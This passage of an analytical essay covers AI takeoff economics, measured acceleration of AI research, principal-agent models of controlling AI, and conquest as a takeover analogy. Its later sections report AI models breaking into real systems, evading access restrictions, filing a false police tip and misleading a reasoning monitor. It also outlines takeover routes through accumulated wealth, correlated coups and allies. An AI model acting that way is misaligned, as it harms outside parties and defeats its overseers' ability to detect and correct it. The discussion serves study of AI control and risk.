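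With an elasticity below one, no share short of 100% is enough. Hanson's equation has an elasticity of one, so keeping some jobs for people only lengthened his machine economy's doubling time from 18 months to 27. With a lower elasticity, those jobs would eventually have determined how fast the whole economy grew.

### Weak links

Economists call a task a weak link if it stays slow or costly and so limits the output of everything that depends on it. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, and that machines make half of the work instant while nobody can speed up the other half. The project now takes 50 days. Total speed has doubled, and no further improvement in the machines can raise it again. In general:

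total speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time unchanged + share of time automated ÷ speed-up of the automated part)

If machines do their half of the tasks ten times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If they do it a thousand times as fast, the project still goes just under twice as fast. With an elasticity of one, by contrast, a tenfold improvement in half of the tasks multiplies output by 3.2 and a thousandfold improvement multiplies it by 32, with no upper limit.

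The formula also shows that most of the gains come late. Making 90% of the work instant speeds up the whole tenfold, and making 99% instant speeds it up a hundredfold. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who worked with Aghion on the equation for ideas, bases his forecast on this. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, published in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, even though American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. But he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors per user as in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the working-paper version, Jones concludes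 that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. Conversable Economist (2026) summarizes his forecast as a modest effect for a decade or two, despite very rapid progress in AI.

Jones and his Stanford colleague Chris Tonetti developed the argument with a model of tasks, which they used to explain past American growth before simulating the future. About half of past growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which reports on a talk they gave at Princeton. The simulations mostly show slow change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites output only 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Even in the fastest scenario, where everything comes to improve the way computer chips do, growth rises to 13% by 2040, according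 to Bayesian Investor (2026). That blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of automation coming sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

History is good evidence that weak links have limited growth so far. Aghion and colleagues calculate that computers became about 100 billion times as fast between the Second World War and 2016, yet growth did not accelerate and may have slowed. But throughout that period people still did all the tasks that machines could not, so we cannot tell from it what happens when machines can do those too. Jones considers a future in which AI does every mental task and advanced robots do every physical one. Human weak links would then disappear, and any remaining weak links would be physical. Power plants, for example, have a maximum efficiency that no amount of intelligence can raise.

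Aghion and colleagues also describe how better AI could slow growth. In their example, every invention has one step that machines can do and another that needs human researchers. Companies pay for the human step because they expect to profit from the invention before a better one replaces it. If machines make their step nearly instant, new inventions replace old ones so quickly that companies can't earn back the cost of the human step, and research stops. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the remaining human tasks could hold back growth by weakening the incentive to do research, as well as by being slow.

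### How much growth economists expect

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, writing in September 2026, expect AI to bring growth of 4% to 5%. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reproduces the opening of their essay, which lists the forecasts they were answering. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay "Situational Awareness", thought growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year.

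The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, based on the weak-link formula, of how much of the economy's work would have to become instant over ten years to raise growth from 2% to each forecast rate, if nobody could speed up the rest.

| Forecast | Growth a year | Output doubles in | Work that must become instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 14–18 years | 18–25% |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years | 53–70% |
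| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 years | 91% |
| Douglas | 100% | 1 year | 99.9% |

The column somewhat overstates the requirement because it omits the new machines and inventions that a richer economy would pay for. But it shows why even Moll and Imas's forecast is a large departure from the past, and why forecasters who expect machines to do nearly everything disagree so strongly with those who don't. Among the low forecasts, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of 0.5% to output over a decade, according to Markus' Academy (2026).

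Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes explosive growth more seriously than Jones does. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models in which AI replaces workers, so that machines help produce more machines, and models in which it also replaces researchers, so that machines help produce better ones. The first change usually speeds up growth, and the second speeds it up further. They concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably bring about both changes.

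Jones and Korinek largely agree on the theory. Jones helped derive the conditions for infinite growth, and Korinek's argument concerns AI advanced enough to meet them. They differ more over how long the last human tasks will take to automate. Neither an equation nor the recent record of AI forecasts can settle that question. Those forecasts mostly concerned test scores and revenue, and a task that no test measures could easily become a weak link.

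### METR's study of Anthropic

Machines should first affect the growth of ideas in AI research, since developers can use each new model immediately. It is also the only field where an outsider has measured the effect from inside a company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of benchmark scores, processing power used for training, headcount and AI use.

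The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to a doubling for its overall judgment, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

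When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend, but only people with access to those models can check.

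The public evidence has other limits. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely the scores match usefulness in the wider world. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it removed most of the key evidence to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

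### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was substantially uncertain about its 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Researchers saw only "signs of life" of such contributions. People were therefore still involved, and AI was helping them work faster.

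Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimated how much faster they must be going. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she reasons in steps:

1. AI capability grows through larger training runs and through better methods. If both used to contribute equally and the growth of training runs stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If training runs used to contribute a third, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast.
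2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time. If the two matter equally, speeding up methods two to three times requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. To keep up the pace for several months, the speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to her estimate but only weakly supports it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, criticized its sample size and the framing of its questions, and pointed to previous research showing that people find such effects hard to judge.

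Cotra's second step assumes an elasticity of one between researchers and experiments, so enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of compute, which would be impossible if research had strict weak links. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, considers the same problem for programming inside an AI company. If tasks other than coding take half of researchers' time and cannot be skipped, even instant coding can only double output. If a company produced far more than twice as much code, that would be evidence against so strict a limit, but only if the extra code was useful.

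More experiments could account for some of the acceleration too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute for training a final model. He uses this equation:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

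To triple the pace with labor alone, Anthropic would need 7.4 times as much labor. If it also tripled its research compute, three times as much labor would be enough. Tadepalli estimates that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Even with his objection, AI remains part of the explanation, because it made the extra compute worth buying. But if each round of improvement needs more chips, the acceleration also depends on money, factories and electricity from outside the company, much as Engelbart's small team depended on other people's technology. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result favors regulating compute for research.

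It is too early to tell whether METR's doubling is a lasting explosion or a temporary boost, because in the equation for ideas a single wave of automation can also double the pace for a while. Suppose a laboratory's research effort has been growing by 50% a year, compounded continuously, and AI then gives it one boost that doubles the laboratory's pace. If effort afterwards grows at the old rate, the pace falls to 1.44 times the original after a year and 1.23 times after two. AI has to add more help every year to hold the pace at double. To raise it further, AI has to add help faster than discoveries get harder. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Another year of measurements would be much better evidence than the first doubling.

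### Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's figures

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*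 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. A day earlier, in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both judgments can be true, because the announcement is about where the company's research is going and the safety document is about a single model. Because the announcement depends partly on a forecast, it is weaker evidence of self-improvement than METR's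 measurements.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains.

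An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an internal index, and the company may have changed between October and late November. But both statements could be true. If discoveries keep getting harder, a laboratory needs more research effort every year just to maintain its pace. AI could supply most of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without speeding them up. The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence about acceleration. METR's comparison of progress before and after AI began helping is more informative, though so far it covers only one company.

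### Rapid progress in AI with slow growth in output

The weak-link formula shows how Anthropic's models can improve twice as fast as before while the world economy grows at 3% a year. If AI makes a tenth of the economy's work a thousand times as productive over ten years and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by 11%, or about 1% a year. Making that tenth a million times as productive would add almost nothing more.

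Aghion and colleagues separate ability at mental tasks from ability at physical ones. In one of their examples, an AI improves its own mental abilities so fast that they become infinite in a finite time. If production also needs physical work, even unlimited intelligence may have only a modest direct effect on output. Output keeps rising with intelligence only if the AI can also find ways to do physical tasks much better, and natural limits could prevent that.

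Companies also take time to change how they work. Markus' Academy reports that the economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues used central-bank surveys to ask 6,000 executives about AI. About 70% of the firms used it, but it had little effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. Managers know their own firms, but none of them has run a company in which machines do most of the thinking, so their forecasts have the same weakness as everyone else's.

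The kind of growth that matters depends on the claim. Hanson's prediction of a new growth mode is about economic output, so a doubling in the pace of AI research doesn't confirm it. Good's argument and the case for foom depend on AI getting better at AI research, which can happen in a few buildings before it affects national statistics. Slow GDP growth is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff, but it is stronger evidence if AI progress depends on chips and power stations that the rest of the economy can build only slowly.

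The argument that AI is dangerous may not depend on high output either. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would not do most of the economy's work, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

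## Firms and hired agents as a model for controlling AI

People already delegate important work to others who know more than they do. Patients can't check a surgeon's technique, and shareholders see little of what a chief executive does. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent has its own aims and the principal can't observe everything the agent knows and does. Hanson argues that an AI would be another agent of this kind, so research on hired people is a guide to how well an AI's owners could control it.

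### What an unwatched agent costs

Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success if the agent does little and an 80% chance if the agent works hard. Hard work costs the agent 10 in effort. A principal who could watch would simply offer 10 for hard work and nothing otherwise. A principal who sees only whether the project succeeds has to promise a bonus for success, and the agent will work hard only if:

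0.8 × bonus − 10 ≥ 0.4 × bonus

The smallest bonus that satisfies this is 25. The agent then earns 20 on average (80% of 25), which is 10 more than the 10 it would have accepted to cover its effort. That surplus is the agency rent.

The rent depends heavily on the details. If an idle agent succeeded 60% of the time, success would be weaker evidence of effort, so the bonus would have to be 50 and the rent would be 30. The rent could disappear if the principal could also fine the agent for failure. For example, paying 15 for success and collecting 10 for failure gives a hard-working agent exactly 10 on average. Competition can also eliminate the rent if rival agents can pay for the job in advance.

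Principals can also lose value that no agent gains. If success is worth 40, hard work adds 16 to the project's expected value and costs 10. But the principal would have to pay 20 to get it, so the work doesn't happen. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) uses "agency failure" for cases like this, in which a difficult relationship gives the principal less than a perfect one would.

### An agent that can take the asset

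At worst, this agent does no work. Suppose it also looks after an asset worth 1,000 that it could steal. If it steals the asset, it loses its pay, and it has to return the asset if caught. Theft is then worth 1,000 multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, and honest work has to pay at least as much. The table shows how much the agent must earn beyond the cost of its effort. This amount is never less than 10, because the principal still has to make hard work worthwhile.

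| Chance of punishment | Rent needed if a caught thief only returns the asset | Rent needed if a caught thief also pays a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 10 |
| 10% | 900 | 800 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When punishment is nearly certain, the ordinary rent is enough to keep the agent honest. As punishment becomes less likely, the agent has to receive a larger share of the asset's value as a reward for not stealing it. A heavy penalty keeps that reward small when it is likely to be enforced, but has no effect when it can't be. An AI that nobody could stop or punish would be in the bottom row, whatever its contract specified, so the outcome depends largely on whether law and property rights can still be enforced against a much stronger party.

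### Hanson's reply to Christiano

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff and has described how one could still lead to catastrophe. In the passages that Hanson quotes, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods, such as raising profits or reducing complaints to the police. It helps less with goals that are hard to measure, such as choosing policies that make society better. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and law enforcement reduces complaints by creating a false sense of security. People gradually lose their influence over events, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

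In the second part of the scenario, some systems start to seek influence for its own sake. They spread because they perform well by whatever standard people use to judge them. Eventually many fail at once, in ways people can't reverse. An automated company, for example, "may just take the money and run".

Hanson interpreted this as a claim that smarter agents would take so much more rent, and cause so much more agency failure, that people would end up far worse off. He knew of no economic literature that supported it. He thought it more plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work. In the example above, if success is worth 100, the rent is one-eighth of the project's expected value of 80. Multiplying every quantity by ten leaves that share unchanged, so both the agent and the principal gain more.

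Economists have found many conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Hanson pointed out that intelligence is not among them. Economists typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, which he described as "infinitely smart", yet agents in their models usually still earn modest rents.

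He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who needs help managing a fortune or a kingdom. He wrote that it was "far from obvious" that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and he suspected the child would do better. He concluded that people who think AI is radically different should have to show why. He thought that even if they did, it was too early to look for solutions, because nobody yet knew what powerful AI would be like.

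The twelve-year-old ruler is a better comparison than a typical employer because the child's advisers are more experienced and capable than the child. But the child's title, treasury and guards depend on other adults who respect the law or have their own reasons to protect the throne. Hanson varied the advisers' intelligence but kept those protections in place, whereas Christiano's scenario is about losing them.

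### Children who lost their thrones

The example reminded Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, of real monarchs. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019), he lists several whose agents turned on them:

- Edward V of England was twelve when his "protector" took the throne as Richard III, and Richard probably had him killed.
- Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him.
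- The Guangxu Emperor of China came to the throne as a child, and the Empress Dowager Cixi, who had been his regent, later put him under house arrest. He was an adult by then, so his case is a poorer match for Hanson's.

Armstrong argued that Hanson had taken his evidence from economics (the top rows of the table), where strong institutions punish outrageous behavior. In politics, agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI agents, and Armstrong didn't think people could count on that.

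Armstrong's list of deposed child rulers doesn't show whether a cleverer agent is safer or more dangerous, because neither he nor Hanson counted how often child rulers fell. One reader objected that Armstrong had picked out the failures, and that the useful comparison is between child rulers and adult ones. If advisers depose both equally often, the gap in ability probably doesn't matter much. Armstrong agreed that child rulers were relevant mainly because Hanson had brought them up, and said he wanted to show a kind of agency failure that economists rarely list, which his examples do.

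### What economists leave out of their models

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the principal-agent literature to see how much they could learn from it about AI. They searched widely and consulted several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Economists usually study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. The large literature Hanson relies on therefore contains very little about the situation he wanted to predict.

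They also found that results from one model often don't carry over to another. In the worked example, the rent was 10, 30, 0 or 1,000 depending on how informative success was, whether the agent could pay a fine and whether it could steal, so none of those numbers is a general estimate of what agents take.

The assumption of perfect rationality is less reassuring than Hanson suggested, for a similar reason. A perfectly rational agent in an economic model picks the best action from a list written by the economist. The list may contain only "work" and "don't work", and more intelligence can't help the agent find a third option. Most economists also assume that the principal knows the whole list. But many people who fear AI expect a very capable system to find a harmful action that its owners had never considered.

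Carlier and Davidson borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine develops a fast-acting catalyst, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. Economists can model a principal who doesn't know that the agent could take such an action. In one of the few such models they found, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-term results by sacrificing future profits, and the worker does so. The harm follows almost directly from the assumption that the employer doesn't know. Such a model can't show whether the designers of a real AI have overlooked something.

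Hanson replied that people can dismiss any theory by pointing out that its assumptions are unproven, and that real employers are often unaware of what their workers might do. He argued that if this unawareness caused a large share of actual agency problems, economists would have had good reason to study it. He also denied having called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, saying that he had only put the burden of argument on people who consider AI exceptional. That more modest claim is easier to defend, but the literature includes almost no cases of a principal less intelligent than its agent, so it doesn't justify putting much of a burden on anyone.

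### How ordinary rents could become a loss of control

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required extremely high rents, and he said it didn't. AI systems might collect and keep rents of the usual size and eventually have more influence than people. The main loss would happen later, outside the job that produced the rents. If an agent buys a gun with its earnings and shoots its employer, calculations of agency rent don't include the employer's loss. Rents are therefore too narrow a measure of the danger, even if economists have estimated them correctly.

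Even modest rents could add up. Suppose AI systems have accumulated 1% as much wealth as people own, and all wealth earns 10% a year. The systems reinvest everything, while people spend half their returns. The systems' wealth then grows by 10% a year and people's by 5%, so the systems catch up after about 99 years without taking any more rent. By then people are about 125 times as rich as at the start, and they have grown richer every year. Christiano worries that people would still have lost control of the future, and that the systems might then use force.

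This route depends on whether the systems can keep what they earn. Hanson and Christiano agreed that the ordinary proceeds of an AI's work would go to its owners, so only rents could make the AI itself rich. A program that its owner switches off after each task has little opportunity to save. Carlier and Davidson also expected more complicated tasks to raise rents because they are harder to monitor, but an owner can copy an AI much more easily than train a new worker, so competition might lower rents. Copies might also coordinate unusually easily, which Hanson lists as one of the conditions that make agents harder to manage.

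### Contracts and motives

Armstrong's objection about enforcement has a possible answer. People write or train software to behave in a certain way rather than signing a contract with it, so a "contract" with an AI may be better understood as a metaphor for setting its motives. One reader of the review argued that such a contract is self-enforcing, because an AI that wants to do its job doesn't need a court to make it do so and has a reason to protect its motives from change.

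This would remove the agent from the table, because an agent that doesn't want the asset needs no payment to leave it alone. But it would also make the economic literature less useful, because economists normally take an agent's wishes as given and ask which rewards and punishments will make it cooperate. Whether training can give an AI the intended wishes is a question for computer scientists. Studies of employees can't answer it, because employers have never had the power to set their employees' wishes. If the training goes slightly wrong, the AI would have the same reasons to protect its bad motives as it would have had to protect good ones.

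Carlier and Davidson preferred to keep legal enforcement and motives separate, though they agreed that both matter. They also thought enforcement would probably hold as long as people used AI, because people would stop using systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. That is plausible when failures are frequent and small, but less so when a system behaves well for years and then fails once, or when a company believes its competitors will use such systems anyway.

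An early experiment found that an AI's trained motives can conflict with its employer's. Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), whose abstract appears in the comments on Hanson's essay, gave AI agents a simple online shopping task. Agents based on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for, and GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its training. Both models are now old, but the result illustrates a problem that the metaphor obscures. The company training an AI and the customer using it may want different things, so the customer can have an agency problem even if the AI's motives match the company's wishes perfectly.

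### Large organizations as superintelligences

In 2023 Hanson wrote that large organizations are already "super-intelligences" compared with a single person, and that people mostly keep them under control. Their leaders take rents at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, more so in nonprofits and publicly traded companies than in privately held ones. Leaders also sometimes seize whole countries in coups. But he argued that competition between organizations keeps the overall harm tolerable.

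He accepted that AI would be harder for people to control because it would be faster, more competent and culturally distant. People who are distant from their leaders, such as the poor, already tend to pay higher rents. But he thought rents two to four times as high would be tolerable and would leave people with "a rich and growing future".

If rents are the only cost, his arithmetic works. Suppose rents now take 5% of income and rise to 20%. People would then keep 80% instead of 95%, about a sixth less. In an economy that doubled every three months, growth would make up that loss in about three weeks.

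Hanson also expected occasional coups by AI ventures, and his conclusion depends on no venture being large. Suppose that 1% of ventures turn on their owners each year. With a thousand equal ventures that fail independently, owners as a group lose about 1% of their wealth a year, which a growing economy can easily replace. If one venture controls everything, its owners have a 1% chance of losing it all each year and about a 40% chance over fifty years. A thousand ventures that all run copies of the same AI could be closer to the second case, because whatever made one copy turn on its owner might affect the rest. Christiano had this kind of correlated failure in mind.

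In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira objected to comparing AI with human organizations. He agreed that large organizations are somewhat superintelligent, but he expected AI to go much further. He imagined an AI smarter than a team of a hundred people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. He argued that we can learn very little about managing such an AI from our success in managing groups of humans.

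Organizations differ from a self-improving AI in kind as well as in degree. A company can do things that no individual could, but every decision passes through people who think at human speed and have lives outside the company. Employees can refuse an order, leave for a competitor or go to the police, and auditors can read employees' memos to one another. Much of outsiders' control over a company depends on the people inside it. A company staffed by AI would lose that protection unless the AI systems were also willing to refuse orders and report wrongdoing.

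### How long misbehavior went unnoticed

Hanson had a good answer to Shapira's imagined superintelligence. He wrote in the comments that an AI becomes overwhelmingly intelligent only after a period of growth, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control that growth earlier. This fits his view that ordinary software testing would reveal an AI's bad behavior during a decade-long transition.

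One commenter replied that AI companies had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop training when an AI acquired them. Ordinary software is full of bugs, and companies tend to fix the bugs whose effect on revenue they can measure. Hanson answered that businesses track revenue in great detail and would investigate if unhappy customers began to leave. The commenter doubted that a dangerous AI would drive customers away before it tried to take over.

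There is now some evidence on how quickly a leading developer notices unintended actions by its models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on access to data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal.

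The case with the clearest timeline occurred during an automated test, when Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description of a suspect. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

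The tip had gone to spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. The people affected by the mistake didn't know about it, and no customer had a reason to complain, so the commercial feedback Hanson described could not have revealed the mistake.

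Anthropic's instructions to Claude had a gap of the kind that economists usually assume away. ABC News reports that the company had forbidden Claude to open or sign in to accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The agent didn't need superhuman ingenuity to take an action missing from the principal's list, because it came across a web page that nobody had thought about in advance.

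Anthropic took longer to discover a more serious incident. In July it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a September assessment, Anthropic explained that the search had missed some records, and that it found a fourth case in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation. That break-in had happened about seven months earlier, in January, and involved an early version of what was by then an older model. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misbehavior this severe.

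These cases partly support Hanson, who expected companies to learn from small failures. Anthropic found the problems, none of them led to a disaster, and it responded by adding tests and monitoring. In October it also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

The delays are more troubling given the speed of change he predicted. Seven months is short in a ten-year transition, but in an economy that doubled every month, output would grow 128-fold between the incident and its discovery. An AI company could also progress fast enough to replace the model several times before anyone understood what the original had done.

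The delays might also be longer for an AI that was trying to hide. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in the four break-ins, and the records were available throughout. But one of the company's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most worrying break-in. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Another new system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behavior in tests.

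People can't read enough of these records to do the checking themselves. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which the company used Claude to review. This review turned up no further incidents as severe as the four already known. But the search relied on one agent to report on others of the same family, so its value depends on how likely they are to share blind spots.

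## Conquest and monopoly: the largest gaps in power between human groups

Hanson's comparisons with firms and hired agents assume that a court, an owner or a rival can still punish the stronger party. Conquests are the closest historical cases in which nobody could. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used three conquests to challenge a common argument against AI takeover. According to this argument, a new AI would start in one laboratory with few resources, so it could take over only with almost godlike technology that outmatched the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese had won control of enormous regions in the early sixteenth century with a far smaller technological advantage.

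He was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail when he wrote. He later read several histories and kept his conclusion. Historians tell parts of the story differently, and some of the differences affect what the story implies about AI.

### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out in 1520. He began his final assault in May 1521 and captured the city.

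By then he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up about 1% of their own army, which was roughly as large as the Aztec one. Cortés's force had grown at least 160-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once.

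Growth by conquest differs from the growth Hanson considers when he asks whether one AI project could outgrow the world. A conqueror can grow much faster than any economy because it can take over existing people and equipment instead of producing anything itself.

The Spaniards' most important allies came from the city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that the Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards before joining them. They then supplied tens of thousands of warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the terrain. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the losers and left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs expected a similar arrangement, but Spain intended to rule directly. The Tlaxcaltecs spent the rest of the century negotiating for partial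 self-government, and did better than most of their neighbors.

Their choice was reasonable given every war they had known. Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover that begins similarly, with a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The group with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are in charge.

Weapons helped Cortés, but less than the popular story suggests. His men's early firearms took about two minutes to reload, and many of them swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The historian Matthew Restall attributes the Aztec defeat to disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel, according to ICT, a Native American news outlet. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, agrees with Restall about the steel sword but says he understates Spain's superiority in weapons.

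Smallpox probably arrived with a second Spanish force, which the governor had sent to arrest Cortés. It killed his allies as well as his enemies, and Kokotajlo thinks it had fairly little to do with the fall of the city. The political scientist Jason Sharman gives disease more weight than military superiority in the Americas, according to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*. The two views are compatible if allies explain the victory of 1521 and epidemics explain why Spain could later break its treaties with those allies and keep control.

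Kokotajlo guesses that the missing ingredient is experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country better. Spaniards had already practiced conquest in the Canary Islands, and the Aztecs had never dealt with such strangers. Restall's account makes this less convincing. According to a summary on the history website Not Even Past, Cortés was a follower during the conquest of Cuba, his captains made the key decisions in Mexico, and his later expeditions to Honduras and California exposed his incompetence. If he failed later despite having more experience, the situation in Mexico probably mattered more than his cunning. Many of the Aztec empire's subjects and neighbors already wanted to bring it down.

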